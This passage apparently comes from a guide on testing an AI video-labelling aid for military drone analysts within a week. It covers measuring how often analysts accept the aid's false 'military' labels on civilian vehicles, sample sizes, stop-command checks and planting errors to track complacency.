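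If testers have only a week, they should start by running the model on stored clips, sorted by terrain and vehicle type. This takes a night and needs no analysts. The results show where the model fails, and so which clips to use in tests with people.

The first test with people should measure how often ordinary analysts, at a realistic workload, accept the aid's most harmful errors. For the video aid, these are "military" labels on civilian vehicles. Testing the model alone cannot measure this acceptance rate. Multiplying it by the aid's own error rate gives the share of civilian vehicles that end up with the wrong label. Trust, usability and understanding can be measured later, because they matter mostly for their effect on the acceptance rate.

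Twelve analysts could each label 100 clips in a morning. The aid's labels would be wrong for 20 of those clips, which matches its usual error rate. If answers from the same analyst have a correlation of 0.1, the 240 answers to wrong labels provide about as much information as 83 independent answers. If analysts catch half of the errors, the confidence interval extends about 11 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to show whether analysts, on average, check the labels or merely approve them, but not to compare two similar screens. The log also records how long each decision took, and a workload questionnaire adds a few minutes.

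In the afternoon, the testers can check that the stop command works over a poor link and that analysts know what the drone does after the command. If analysts accept most of the harmful errors, the commander can keep the aid out of targeting and use it only for tasks such as counting traffic while the developers work on the screen. A week is too short to show whether analysts will grow complacent or lose skill, so if the commander fields the aid, the unit should record each analyst's unaided accuracy beforehand and plant errors from the first day of use.
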